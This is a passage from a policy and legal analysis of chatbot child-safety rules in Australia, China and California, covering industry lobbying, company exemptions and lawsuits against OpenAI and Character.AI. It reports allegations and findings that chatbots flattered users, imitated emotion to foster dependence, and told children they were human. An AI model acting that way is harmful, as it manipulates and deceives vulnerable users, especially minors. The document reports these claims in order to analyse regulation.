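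The regulator began by sending legal notices to Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI in October 2025, after registering the codes but before they took effect. The companies had to explain how they protected children or risk penalties of up to A$825,000 a day, according to the eSafety Commissioner's *eSafety requires providers of AI companion chatbots to explain*. The resulting report came out in March 2026. According to Biometric Update's *Companion chatbots not doing enough to protect kids*, it found that none of the four had meaningful age checks, and most did not automatically refer users to support when they discussed suicide or self-harm. It also found that Nomi and Chub AI had no dedicated moderation staff.

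Given these findings, the code's age checks are unlikely to have come from companion chatbot companies, since popular ones relied on users to state their own age. Identity checks and age estimation were more familiar from other online services and foreign laws.

The regulator does not appear to have issued a formal direction or sought a penalty against a chatbot company under the codes. The first compliance reports are not due until at least March 2027. The regulator told Reuters that if foreign companies ignore it, it could act against the search engines and app stores through which Australians find their products.

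### China's measures on human-like services

China's rules deal directly with the relationship between a person and a chatbot. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued them on 10 April 2026 with four other bodies, including the police ministry and the market regulator. They took effect on 15 July. Article 2, as translated in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), covers services that imitate a natural person's personality, way of thinking and communication style to provide sustained emotional interaction to the public in China.

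The measures combine several kinds of duty:

- **Emotional dependence:** Providers must not generate content that fosters unhealthy dependence and damages users' real relationships. Content that provokes extreme emotions in minors is also prohibited.
- **Heavy use:** Providers must warn users about excessive use and intervene when they detect signs of addiction.
- **Crisis intervention:** Under Article 13, providers must promptly identify risks to users' safety and take emergency measures, as Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence* describes.
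- **Minors and elderly users:** Both groups receive additional protection.
- **Security assessment:** Providers must assess the safety of their services.
- **Conversation data:** Providers may not train models on users' sensitive conversations.

Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) gives AI companions, emotional care and virtual relationships as examples of services the rules cover.

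The extra protection for elderly users has no equivalent in Australia's codes or California's companion laws. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the measures for using a single criterion to decide who is vulnerable. They would also consider a user's mental state. A severely depressed 35-year-old may need more protection from a companion chatbot than a healthy 70-year-old. They also find it unclear which companies are responsible and want separate duties for direct and indirect providers. This matters when one company develops a model and another builds a companion app on it.

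董 and 汪 cite a 2025 policy from China's State Council that calls for faster development of AI applications, including companion chatbots. The measures are meant to encourage the industry while limiting some of its products.

### What changed after the consultation

The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January 2026. The draft, reproduced in Huanqiu's *国家互联网信息办公室就《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见* (2025), covered products that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with people. The final rules apply only if the emotional interaction is sustained.

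This word could exclude many ordinary products. The draft might have covered a shopping assistant that apologises warmly for a late parcel, because it imitates a considerate person and responds to the customer's frustration. The final measures probably don't cover it, because the exchange ends when the customer has an answer. They still cover a virtual girlfriend that remembers earlier conversations.

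Companies had an interest in this change, and some warned that rigid rules would hinder innovation. But the two versions do not show who asked for it, and a regulator might also have wanted to avoid supervising every polite customer-service bot.

### Teen modes were already a legal duty

Chinese apps already had teen modes before the measures, but the state had required such modes since at least March 2022, when rules on recommendation algorithms took effect. The apps' teen modes therefore do not show that the regulator took its protections for minors from the companies. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) explains that the 2022 rules required providers to offer a mode for minors that limits the type of content and the time they spend. The rules also required services suited to elderly users.

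The special treatment of both groups therefore more likely came from the 2022 rules than from any company's own choice. If a Chinese chatbot had a time limit for teenagers in 2025, its developer may have been following the law or extending a feature that the law required elsewhere. But companies could have invented teen modes before 2022 and influenced those earlier rules.

The measures also belong to a wider government programme. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) groups them with new rules on AI ethics reviews, standards for humanoid robots and draft rules on digital humans, all from the same few weeks. That makes it less likely that one company's safeguards prompted the regulator to act.

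### Chinese assistants removed their custom characters

The largest Chinese assistants responded by removing a popular feature. Users had been able to create a character with a short written description, and common choices included virtual boyfriends and girlfriends, unlicensed therapists and imitations of pop stars. Chen (2026), in *Are we human?*, reported on 5 July that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable such features in their assistants, Doubao and Qwen. The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas* gives the dates:

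| Assistant | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao | Tencent | Removed the feature in June |
| Qwen | Alibaba | Set 10 July to remove human-like agents and 15 July for further agent features |
| Doubao | ByteDance | Set 15 July to remove custom characters |

Doubao has more than 300 million monthly users, so this is a large change. It is also one of the clearest cases of a chatbot rule changing products. The companies acted within weeks of one another, just before the rules took effect.

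But the measures still allow companion chatbots, and ByteDance did not abandon them. Doubao's notice sent users to a separate companion app, according to The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules*. The likely reason is that the measures apply to services that provide sustained emotional interaction. An assistant that answers questions and writes emails probably does not provide it, but one that also hosts a virtual boyfriend does. With companions in a separate app, ByteDance can apply the warnings, assessments and emergency measures there and keep them out of its main product.

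The change may still reduce the use of AI companions, because some people who came across them in Doubao will not install a separate app. The most attached users presumably will, and the effect on them depends on how well the companion app complies with the measures.

### Similar safeguards from different authors

The table compares Australia's code for stand-alone chatbots with China's measures.

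| | Australia's code | China's measures |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Industry associations, at the regulator's request | Government bodies |
| What brings a chatbot under the rules | It can produce restricted material | It offers sustained emotional interaction |
| Minors | Age checks or blocked material, depending on risk | Additional protection, including from content that provokes extreme emotions |
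| Emotional dependence | No provision | Ban on content that fosters unhealthy dependence |
| Heavy use | No provision | Warnings and intervention |
| Users in danger | Information about support services, for high-risk chatbots | Identification of risks and emergency measures |

China's measures resemble California's reminders and crisis protocols more closely than Australia's code does, although no American developer is known to have helped write China's measures. A government can arrive at these safeguards by considering the product's obvious dangers, such as people talking to a chatbot for too long or being suicidal when they use it. A law's resemblance to a developer's safeguards is therefore weak evidence that the law came from the developer.

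China's case is not a fully independent test, because its regulator published the draft about ten weeks after Newsom signed California's law, when American lawsuits over chatbots and suicide were already widely known. Chinese officials may have borrowed from California, which would explain the similarity without a company's direct involvement. They may also have known about the notices and pop-ups in American apps, so developers could have had some indirect influence.

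Industry associations wrote Australia's codes, but the Commissioner chose the subject, suggested measures, objected to the first drafts and had the chatbot rules extended. Someone who knew only who wrote the codes would overestimate how much of the content came from companies. The successive drafts and the Commissioner's requests are better evidence, because they show which requirements the associations offered and which they added under pressure.

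## Which companies gain and which are exempt

A company can gain from a chatbot rule it did not write if compliance costs its competitors more. It can also back a moderate rule to avoid a strict one. Economists described both strategies long before chatbots existed. California is a good place to look for them because OpenAI opposed state AI laws in 2025 but backed Adam's Law in 2026, and the law exempts some companies from its most expensive duties.

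### Two reasons to welcome regulation

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) describes the first strategy. A firm that raises its competitors' costs can profit even if they stay in the market, because they will charge more or sell less, and the firm can then raise its own price or take some of their customers. By contrast, a firm that cuts its prices to ruin a competitor loses money at first and recovers it only if the competitor leaves. Regulation is one way to raise competitors' costs, and the firm can gain from it even if its own costs rise too. If the firm sells the same quantity q at a price that is higher by Δp, while its cost per unit rises by Δc, its profit changes by (Δp − Δc) × q, so it gains if its price rises by more than its cost per unit.

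John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett (2000) modelled the second strategy in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, using pollution as their example. Companies first decide how much to clean up voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to campaign for a law, which takes time and money. If they do, both sides lobby and legislators set a rule. Companies can therefore clean up just enough that a law is no longer worth campaigning for. Consumers may be better off too, because they get part of what they wanted without having to campaign. In American data on toxic chemicals, the economists found that firms cut their releases when membership of conservation groups grew, which fits the idea that firms were responding to the threat of regulation.

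The two strategies lead to different lobbying. A company that wants to raise its rivals' costs should want a binding law with few exemptions. One that wants to forestall regulation should prefer no law or, failing that, a mild one, and has little reason to object if small competitors are exempt.

### A hypothetical example

Suppose two companies offer chatbots to teenagers and adults. One has ten million users, the other has fifty thousand, and each earns $10 in profit per user per year. Complying with a new law costs each company $600,000 a year for audits and $400,000 for age assurance, regardless of the company's size. These numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any fixed cost.

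| Duties that apply | Yearly cost per user, ten million users | Yearly cost per user, fifty thousand users |
|---|---|---|
| Audits and age assurance | $0.10 | $20 |
| Age assurance only | $0.04 | $8 |
| Age assurance only, at a lower cost of $50,000 | $0.005 | $1 |

If the law requires both audits and age assurance, the small company loses $10 per user and probably closes or leaves the market, while the large one is barely affected. If the law exempts the small company from audits, it makes a profit of $2 per user. If age assurance is also cheap, that profit rises to $9 per user.

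The large company does not necessarily profit when the small one closes. If half of the small company's users switch to it, it gains 25,000 users and $250,000 a year, but the law costs it $1 million. To break even, it would need to win 100,000 users, the equivalent of half the users of four such rivals. It could also profit if weaker competition let it raise its price by 15 cents without losing users. It would then earn 5 cents more per user after covering the cost of the law, or $500,000 a year. But many people use chatbots such as ChatGPT for free, so only subscribers would pay the higher price.

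In California, the fixed cost of age assurance may be closer to the lower figure, because an operator can rely on the age bracket that a parent has set on a child's device. In *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce's coalition of trade associations welcomed this approach because businesses would not have to build a second verification system.

### OpenAI's change of strategy

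OpenAI's public position on state laws changed over about a year:

- **August 2025:** OpenAI's chief of global affairs, Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, asked Governor Newsom to treat developers of advanced models as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. In a post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) warned of "a patchwork of state rules".
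- **October 2025:** Newsom vetoed AB 1064, the bill that would have kept many companion chatbots from minors. TechNet, which counted OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among its members, thanked him, as Tech Policy Press reported.
- **January 2026:** OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their competing ballot proposals, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Child Safety Group Back Compromise California Measure* (2026).
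- **August 2026:** OpenAI endorsed SB 1119, which became Adam's Law.
- **September 2026:** The company backed four California bills, including SB 1119, while asking Congress for mandatory national rules. The other three concerned independent safety assessments, standards for AI auditors and protection against biological threats, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*.

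Forlini reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had also given tens of millions of dollars to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposed state AI laws. Because the money was his own, it is weaker evidence of OpenAI's policy than the company's letters are. But it suggests that in 2025 at least one of the company's leaders wanted to prevent state laws rather than shape them.

OpenAI's position on individual bills is harder to establish. Two days after the AB 1064 veto, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office published a statement headlined *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation*. In the headline, her office accused OpenAI of lobbying against her bill, but the text blamed "the tech industry" in general and cited no letter or meeting.

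The change was also less complete than it looks, because in both years OpenAI wanted one set of rules instead of many. In 2025 it hoped California would recognise federal and European standards and so offer other states a model. In 2026 it was helping to write a rule that other states might copy, SB 1119, which O'Leary presented as an opportunity for California to set a standard "in the absence of federal action".

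Lehane's letter does not look like an attempt to burden small rivals. He asked California to exempt smaller developers from requirements that "larger companies are in a better position to bear", and Salop and Scheffman describe the same asymmetry. OpenAI gave up little by asking for this, though, because few small developers compete with its most advanced models. His other request would have helped OpenAI more directly, because the company had just announced it would sign the EU code. Meta had refused to sign, so it would have needed a federal agreement to get the same treatment.

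Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's theory explains more of what happened, but OpenAI did not prevent a law. The company introduced its teen safeguards after a death and a lawsuit, when parents and campaign groups had already organised. The ballot measure was an attempt to settle with one of those groups, Common Sense Media. After the AB 1064 veto, the group had promised in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* to bring back a stronger bill in 2026, but less than three months later it was OpenAI's partner. Other groups kept campaigning, and Children Now complained that the ballot measure had "numerous loopholes".

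OpenAI gained most by avoiding a stricter law. AB 1064 might have shut ChatGPT out of the teenage market, while Adam's Law lets teenagers use it under conditions. In OpenAI's letter to Newsom, *Senate Bill 1119* (2026), O'Leary stressed that teenagers should keep access to AI and that "AI is not social media". OpenAI had reason to want AI treated separately from social media. On the day Newsom signed the bill, he also signed one that bars some online platforms from giving under-16s autoplay and feeds of recommended content, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

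Age assurance may be useful to OpenAI. Less than 24 hours after the AB 1064 veto, Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for "verified adults". OpenAI needs to separate adults from teenagers to do this, so a law requiring it and its competitors to do so would create little extra work for OpenAI.

### What other companies wanted

OpenAI's spokesperson told Forlini that Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic each brought their own "key points" to the negotiations. Most of those points are not public. Forlini describes only one, Anthropic's argument that a company without users under 18 should not have to follow the bill.

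*Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026, for NPR) reported that Google was helping to write chatbot laws in other states while pushing for loopholes, as part of a wider effort by technology companies to exempt some of their key products. Exempting a type of product can help a large company more than exempting companies by size. If a law covers a start-up's only product, a chatbot, but exempts an assistant built into a large company's other services, the start-up pays to comply for everything it sells, while the large company pays for only some of its products.

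Meta's requests on Adam's Law are the least documented. Meta belonged to TechNet, which opposed the Assembly's companion bill unless legislators amended it. But TechNet also represented OpenAI, which later supported the Senate bill, so TechNet's position does not show what each member wanted. Pinterest publicly supported Adam's Law on the day it was signed.

Start-ups spoke mainly through the American Innovators Network. *AB 2023* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the twin bill, reports that the network told legislators annual risk assessments and independent audits would impose disproportionate costs on small companies. The network supported safeguards against suicidal thoughts, parental supervision tools, and rules to stop chatbots from posing as licensed professionals. These measures would mostly restrict what a chatbot does, without requiring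 a company to pay an outside auditor.

### Companies that bar minors

Most of the enacted law's duties apply only to an operator that allows child users "once age has been determined", so a company that bars minors avoids the risk assessments, parental controls, time limits, conduct rules and audits. It must still determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children, as the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* confirms, and it must publish a description of how it complies. Forlini therefore overstates the exemption in writing that Anthropic negotiated its way out of having to abide by the law.

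Without age assurance, Claude would have to limit every user to two hours a day unless Anthropic actually knew that the person was an adult. A programmer who works with Claude all afternoon would reach that limit, so age assurance is Anthropic's only realistic choice. If the company negligently handles age assurance, public prosecutors can seek the same penalties from it as from OpenAI. Families cannot sue over that failure under Adam's Law, because their right to sue covers only duties towards children whom an operator admits as users.

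This arrangement gives Anthropic lower costs than OpenAI but no teenage customers. In the hypothetical example, a company with ten million adult users would pay 4 cents per user instead of 10, a saving too small to affect competition for adults. The larger effect is that OpenAI has one fewer competitor for teenagers, though this is because Anthropic had already given up that market, not because of the law.

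The exemption also has an obvious purpose apart from Anthropic's interests, since a chatbot that never talks to children hardly needs rules about how it talks to them. Any company can use the exemption, including a small one that cannot afford parental controls. If many small companies do, teenagers will be left with a few large providers, even though none of those providers asked for this.

### Companies with less than $500 million in revenue

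Until 2032, an operator does not need an audit if its gross revenue was below $500 million in the previous calendar year. The first audits of existing chatbots are not due until 2029, so the exemption effectively spares small companies for three years. It depends on the operator's revenue rather than the chatbot's number of users, so a free app with millions of teenage users can qualify, and a large retailer does not qualify even if few people use its companion chatbot.

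In the hypothetical example, the exemption reverses part of the effect. If the small company admits minors, it pays $8 per user for age assurance instead of $20 for both duties, while the large company still pays for audits. A company that wanted to use audits against start-ups would have opposed this exemption. OpenAI endorsed the final bill with the exemption in it and told Newsom that it supported independent audits.

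Small companies that admit minors still have to assess risks, maintain a crisis protocol, build parental controls and set up a way for outsiders to report incidents. The costs of doing so are partly fixed too. Requiring a risk assessment before each new or substantially modified chatbot, instead of every year, could also hurt start-ups. A start-up that releases a major update every two months might need six assessments a year instead of one. An older product that rarely changes would need fewer than before.

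Start-ups can avoid age assurance by giving every user the protections meant for children. This could suit a homework tutor that people use for twenty minutes at a time and that doesn't need flattery or expressions of love. It would not suit a company that earns its money from long conversations.

### The dispute over costs

The Chamber of Commerce's coalition objected in most detail to audits. It wrote that companies under the EU's Digital Services Act had spent millions of dollars on outside fees, that there were too few qualified auditors, and that each audit was followed immediately by another. It also doubted that an auditor could judge how a chatbot affects a child's emotions, since researchers who have studied technology and children throughout their careers still disagree. On liability, the coalition feared that each missed notice would count as a separate violation and that companies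 would stop offering tools for children.

Supporters replied that people already bear the burden of unsafe chatbots. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy argued that parents cannot keep up with every new parental control, and that strict default settings would relieve them of that work. Mothers Against Media Addiction compared chatbots to cribs and car seats, which manufacturers must make safe before selling them. Encode, an advocacy group, considered audits and risk assessments essential because young people had seen what social media companies did without such checks.

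These replies justify spending money on safety, but they don't show that an audit is the best way to spend it. The coalition's figures are also a poor guide to what a narrower child safety audit would cost a start-up, because they come from businesses that opposed the audits and they concern audits under a European law.

The legislature accepted some of the objections. In April, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that most of the amendments planned at the time responded to the industry coalition. The campaign group Oakland Privacy had also recommended the later change from yearly audits to one every two years. According to GovBuddy's copy of the law, one audit can cover several comparable chatbots, and a company can reuse an audit done under another law if its scope is similar. Those two provisions will most benefit companies with many products and many regulators.

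### Companion apps

For a companion app, the rules on conduct may matter more than any fixed cost. The Assembly committee named Replika, Character and Nomi as products with custom personas that can serve as friends, romantic partners or therapists. Adam's Law restricts much of what makes these personas appealing to children, including simulated romance. Those rules have no exemption based on company size.

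The market at stake is large. According to figures from Minnesota's Attorney General that the committee cited, roughly half of teenagers used companion chatbots, and 11% used them daily. A romance app can keep its adult users if it bars minors and determines ages properly. If it had relied on users to state their own age, it may discover that some of those it had recorded as adults were 15, and lose them as customers.

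OpenAI could gain here, because its rules already prohibited romance with teenagers and ChatGPT is useful for homework without a romantic persona. A teenager who loses access to a companion app may spend more time on ChatGPT. This fits the theory of raising rivals' costs better than the audits do. But a ban on harmful conduct always costs the most for those who profit from that conduct. If romantic chatbots endanger children, a legislator with no interest in OpenAI's profits would want the same unequal cost.

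### Models that run without an operator

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Adam's Law has no special exemption for such models. Its duties depend on whether someone "makes a companion chatbot available to a user in the state", and that can lead to different results for the same model:

- If a start-up puts the model behind a chat website, the start-up is the operator and must follow the law, even though another company trained the model.
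- If a developer publishes only the parameters, it probably is not an operator, because a companion chatbot must have a "natural language interface" and a file of numbers has none.
- If a teenager downloads the model and runs it at home with separate chat software, there may be no operator at all. The publisher of the software might qualify if it supplies the model and the interface together.

Open-weight models make it cheaper for start-ups to enter the market because they don't have to train their own. But to comply with the rules, a start-up still has to pay to check whether the model flirts with children and add filters if it does. A large developer can train the behaviour out once and use the result in all its products.

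Running the model at home lets the most determined teenagers avoid the rules, but it requires technical skill and a capable computer, so it is unlikely to take many customers from ChatGPT soon. A free app that packages the model for beginners could take more. Its publisher would probably count as an operator, though one exempt from the audit if its revenue was low.

### Self-interest or sincere support?

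OpenAI's endorsement does not reveal its motive, because a company that cared about children and one that feared a stricter law would both have supported the final bill. Its behaviour would be more revealing where the two motives conflict, as they do over the time limits, which reduce teenagers' use of ChatGPT and could send them to a competitor. In the letter, O'Leary looked forward to "opportunities to improve key provisions" as the law takes effect. If OpenAI then tries to loosen the time limits but defends the rules that mainly restrict companion apps, self-interest will be the better explanation. Sincere concern will be more plausible if it defends limits that lose it users, or supports equally strict bills in states where nothing worse is likely to pass.

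Drafts and emails from the private negotiations could also settle part of the question by showing whether OpenAI asked for the audit exemption, merely accepted it or tried to remove it. Campaign finance records would show whether Brockman kept funding opponents of state laws after OpenAI began to endorse such laws.

Measuring who gained will require data that California does not have. The Senate Appropriations Committee's analysis found no objective estimate of how many operators serve the state. The only figure it cited was an estimate of more than 100 companion apps worldwide. Without a count from before July 2027, when most of the duties begin, it will be hard to tell how many small companies the law drove out of the teenage market. Researchers would also need each company's compliance costs and number of teenage users, which companies have little reason to publish.

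## Whether the rules hold and change rivals' products

A rule can raise a competitor's costs only if the competitor has to follow it. Good evidence that it does would be a product that changed because of the rule, a penalty for a company whose product did not change, and a court decision upholding the rule. The American chatbot laws are too new to have produced much of this evidence. In California, companies' main duties towards children start only in July 2027, and the largest lawsuits rely on laws much older than chatbots.

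### Why a changed product proves little

Journalists have tested chatbots before and after SB 243 took effect in January 2026, but they tested different things, so the results cannot show whether chatbots improved. Harrison Dupré's team tested Character.AI's crisis pop-up in late 2024, and Reuters tested Grok's editing of photographs in January 2026.

The Australian regulator's March 2026 report is more relevant to SB 243. It found that most of the four companion services lacked automatic crisis referrals, which California required by then. But the regulator sent its questions in October 2025, before that requirement took effect, and asked about Australian users, so the report does not show that anyone broke California's law.

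The evidence on flattery and on claims to be human is weak for a different reason. It does not show how often chatbots break the rules. Cheng and colleagues measured how often AI models endorse bad behaviour, which is a useful baseline for later comparisons, but they did not test compliance with any law. The attorneys general who wrote to AI companies in December 2025 relied on parents' reports, which can show that a chatbot told a child it was human, but not how often chatbots do so.

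Even running the same test in October 2025 and February 2026 could not isolate the effect of SB 243, because other things changed in between. New York's companion law took effect on 5 November, according to Mondaq's *State "Companion Bot" Laws*. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors later that month, and OpenAI published its principles for under-18s in December. If a chatbot handled suicidal messages better in February, the cause might have been any of these events or simply a newer model.

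Researchers could instead send the same scripted messages from California and from a state without a chatbot law, before and after the California law's start date. Suppose that referrals rose from 40% to 70% of conversations in California and from 40% to 60% in the other state. California would presumably have seen the same 20-point rise without the law, so the researchers would attribute the remaining 10 points to it.

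This method fails if a company adopts California's protocol nationwide, as it may well do to avoid running two versions. Referrals would then reach 70% in both states, and the researchers would calculate an effect of zero even if the law had caused the entire improvement.

A more promising approach is to look for features that companies had no reason to choose apart from the rules. The default time limits in Adam's Law are a better candidate than crisis referrals, which the large developers offered before the law. If several competitors introduce exactly those limits in the summer of 2027, the law will be the most likely cause. Timing also suggests that the rules had an effect in China, where ByteDance and Alibaba removed custom characters just as the new measures took effect.

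A good test would also have to control what the company knows about the user's age. If a tester registers as a 30-year-old and then writes like a 14-year-old, a chatbot that flirts with her may be within the law. The test would need long conversations as well as short ones, because a safeguard that works at first may fail by the hundredth message.

### Lawsuits under older laws

People injured by a violation of SB 243 have been able to sue since January 2026, but the best-known cases cannot test the law because the deaths happened earlier. Sewell Setzer died in February 2024 and Adam Raine in April 2025. On 14 November 2025, seven weeks before SB 243 took effect, lawyers asked California's courts to coordinate eight cases against OpenAI.

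State attorneys general have also used other laws. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe the main charge as false advertising. The states allege that OpenAI presented its products as safe when they were harmful, particularly to children. They also allege that it used sycophancy and imitations of emotion to make users dependent, and that it collected children's data without proper consent. Florida had sued over similar concerns in June, so courts in nine states may now consider many of the same claims.

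The complaints cover some of the same behaviour that Adam's Law restricts, but the legal standard is different. The states are using general consumer law, as the title of *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) indicates. A deception claim depends on whether a product matches its maker's own promises. The complaints cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research and the age ratings it claimed for its app.

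A deception claim binds the company that made the promise more than its competitors. If OpenAI tells parents that ChatGPT will not encourage emotional dependence, a prosecutor can quote that sentence in court. A companion app that promised nothing is harder to sue for deception, even if its chatbot is worse for children. Such enforcement could discourage companies from publishing detailed rules.

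Compulsory disclosure reduces that problem. Adam's Law requires every operator that admits minors to publish a child safety policy, so a careless company can no longer protect itself by staying silent. It can still write a vague policy, but one that misdescribes the product could expose it to the kind of claim OpenAI now faces.

The nine state suits so far contain only allegations. Bernard and Hendrix suggest that an August 2026 settlement with Meta over social media encouraged the attorneys general to pursue other technology companies. Some of the new claims do not concern how a chatbot talks to people. Iowa, for example, brought a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents after the attack on Hugging Face.

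New York's attorney general can enforce the state's companion law directly, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Mondaq. A company that broke the law for a full year would owe at most about $5.5 million. That could put a small companion app out of business, but a company of OpenAI's size could pay it easily.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law nationally, has also been examining companion chatbots. Mondaq's *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal And Legislative Scrutiny* lists the FTC's "6(b) inquiry" among the pressures on the industry. Section 6(b) of the FTC's founding statute lets it order companies to report on their practices without accusing them of anything. The companies' answers could support a later case, but the inquiry does not penalize them or require them to change their chatbots.

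Private suits are multiplying faster than public ones. In the week of the eight state suits, a mother and her two children brought a proposed class action over OpenAI's use of children's data, and the advocacy organisation Tech Justice Law filed four more cases in San Francisco. FIRE's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* cites a tracker that counts nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. (FIRE is the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, the civil liberties group that supported Anthropic in court.)

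### One company's safeguard as evidence against another

A developer's practice can also affect its competitors through private lawsuits, even if no legislature copies it. To win a negligence case, a plaintiff must show that the chatbot's developer owed the user a duty of care, that it breached that duty and that the breach caused the injury. Courts judge breach partly by what other companies do, so if nine of ten chatbots interrupt a user who describes a suicide plan, the tenth chatbot's developer will struggle to argue that interrupting was impractical.

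A company cannot rely as heavily on the opposite argument, that it did what everyone else did. The classic American case is *The T.J. Hooper*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1932. A gale had sunk two coal barges that tugs were towing along the Atlantic coast. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed forecasts that would have led them to seek shelter. Most tugs at the time had no such radios, though one shipping line had fitted them. Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs' owners responsible, writing that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

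By the same reasoning, one chatbot developer's safeguard could count against the rest of the industry by showing that the safeguard was available. It would not settle the case, because a jury would also consider what the safeguard costs, how well it works and whether it causes harm itself. A filter that ended every conversation about suicide would stop a student from discussing *Hamlet* and might leave a desperate user with nobody to talk to.

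**Garcia.** Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, and Google. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed her claims over defective design and failure to warn to proceed. Legal commentators disagree about whether the court found the chatbot to be a "product". Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says that it left the question open, while the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says that it did find the chatbot to be one. Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026* helps to explain the disagreement by reporting that the court focused on features such as the lack of age confirmation and of a way to report problems, which it distinguished from the ideas in the chatbot's messages.

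The case settled before any ruling on its merits, so no jury decided which safeguards Character.AI should have had. The company's crisis pop-up would have been of limited use to Garcia as evidence, because it came nearly eight months after her son's death in February 2024. Courts generally do not let plaintiffs prove negligence by pointing to a defendant's later safety improvements, since that would discourage companies from making them. Safeguards that other companies had before his death would have been stronger evidence.

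Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which does not require proof of fault. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), their complaint alleges that OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If that is true, OpenAI can hardly claim that blocking was technically impossible. It could still argue that ending a conversation with a suicidal teenager is more dangerous than continuing to direct him to help.

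Competitors' practice may help OpenAI more than the Raines. Like OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were already referring suicidal users to help by July 2025, so OpenAI can say it followed industry custom. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, that defence would fail if the jury believed the whole industry should have done more. Character.AI was already showing users a notice after an hour-long session when Adam was using ChatGPT, and the Raines could cite this as a precaution a competitor thought worthwhile.

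The families' case against OpenAI remains undecided. On 3 February 2026 a judge granted the request to coordinate 12 cases, according to San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that he paused them until a trial judge was assigned. On 1 December KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* still described the families as learning whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible. They include the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. A related case over a murder-suicide is proceeding separately in federal court.

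Four of the eight cases in the original request also rely on negligence per se, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) explains. Under this doctrine, breaking a law meant to prevent the harm can itself show a lack of care. The families cite California's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. Later plaintiffs might cite SB 243 or Adam's Law in the same way, and a legislature's list of safeguards would then help define negligence.

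Courts might not allow this for Adam's Law, which sets its own conditions for private suits. The law does not define one of them, "serious emotional distress", as Mondaq's *CALIFORNIA OPENS THE COURTHOUSE DOOR* (2026) points out. A family that could not meet those conditions might bring a negligence claim instead, and a judge would have to decide whether the legislature meant to allow that.

OpenAI is also contesting the product claims, calling ChatGPT a "software based service" in the San Francisco cases. In Florida, survivors and relatives of victims have sued it over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues there that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product at all, according to *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026). In late November it asked the court to dismiss the amended versions of those Florida suits too. If OpenAI wins this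 point, the strict product liability claims will probably fail, but negligence claims could continue because they depend on the company's conduct rather than on whether ChatGPT is a product.

### Is a chatbot's output protected speech?

The First Amendment could defeat both the lawsuits and the state laws, but courts have not settled whether it protects what a chatbot writes. In *Garcia*, Character Technologies argued that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's speech. The National Law Review reports that the judge let the company assert its users' rights but was not prepared to hold that the output was protected speech. That early ruling by one trial judge does not bind other courts. The question has come up again in the Florida State litigation, where a victim's widow argues that free speech does not excuse OpenAI's conduct (Capriel, 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI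 In Shooting Suit*).

FIRE's argument for protection begins with *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, in which two people sued the publisher of a book about mushrooms. They had eaten mushrooms that the book identified as safe, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court rejected their claim, reasoning that a book's paper and binding are a product but its ideas are not, and that authors would avoid useful subjects if they had to pay for every injury. Another appeals court similarly dismissed a mother's claim that the game Dungeons & Dragons had caused her son's suicide.

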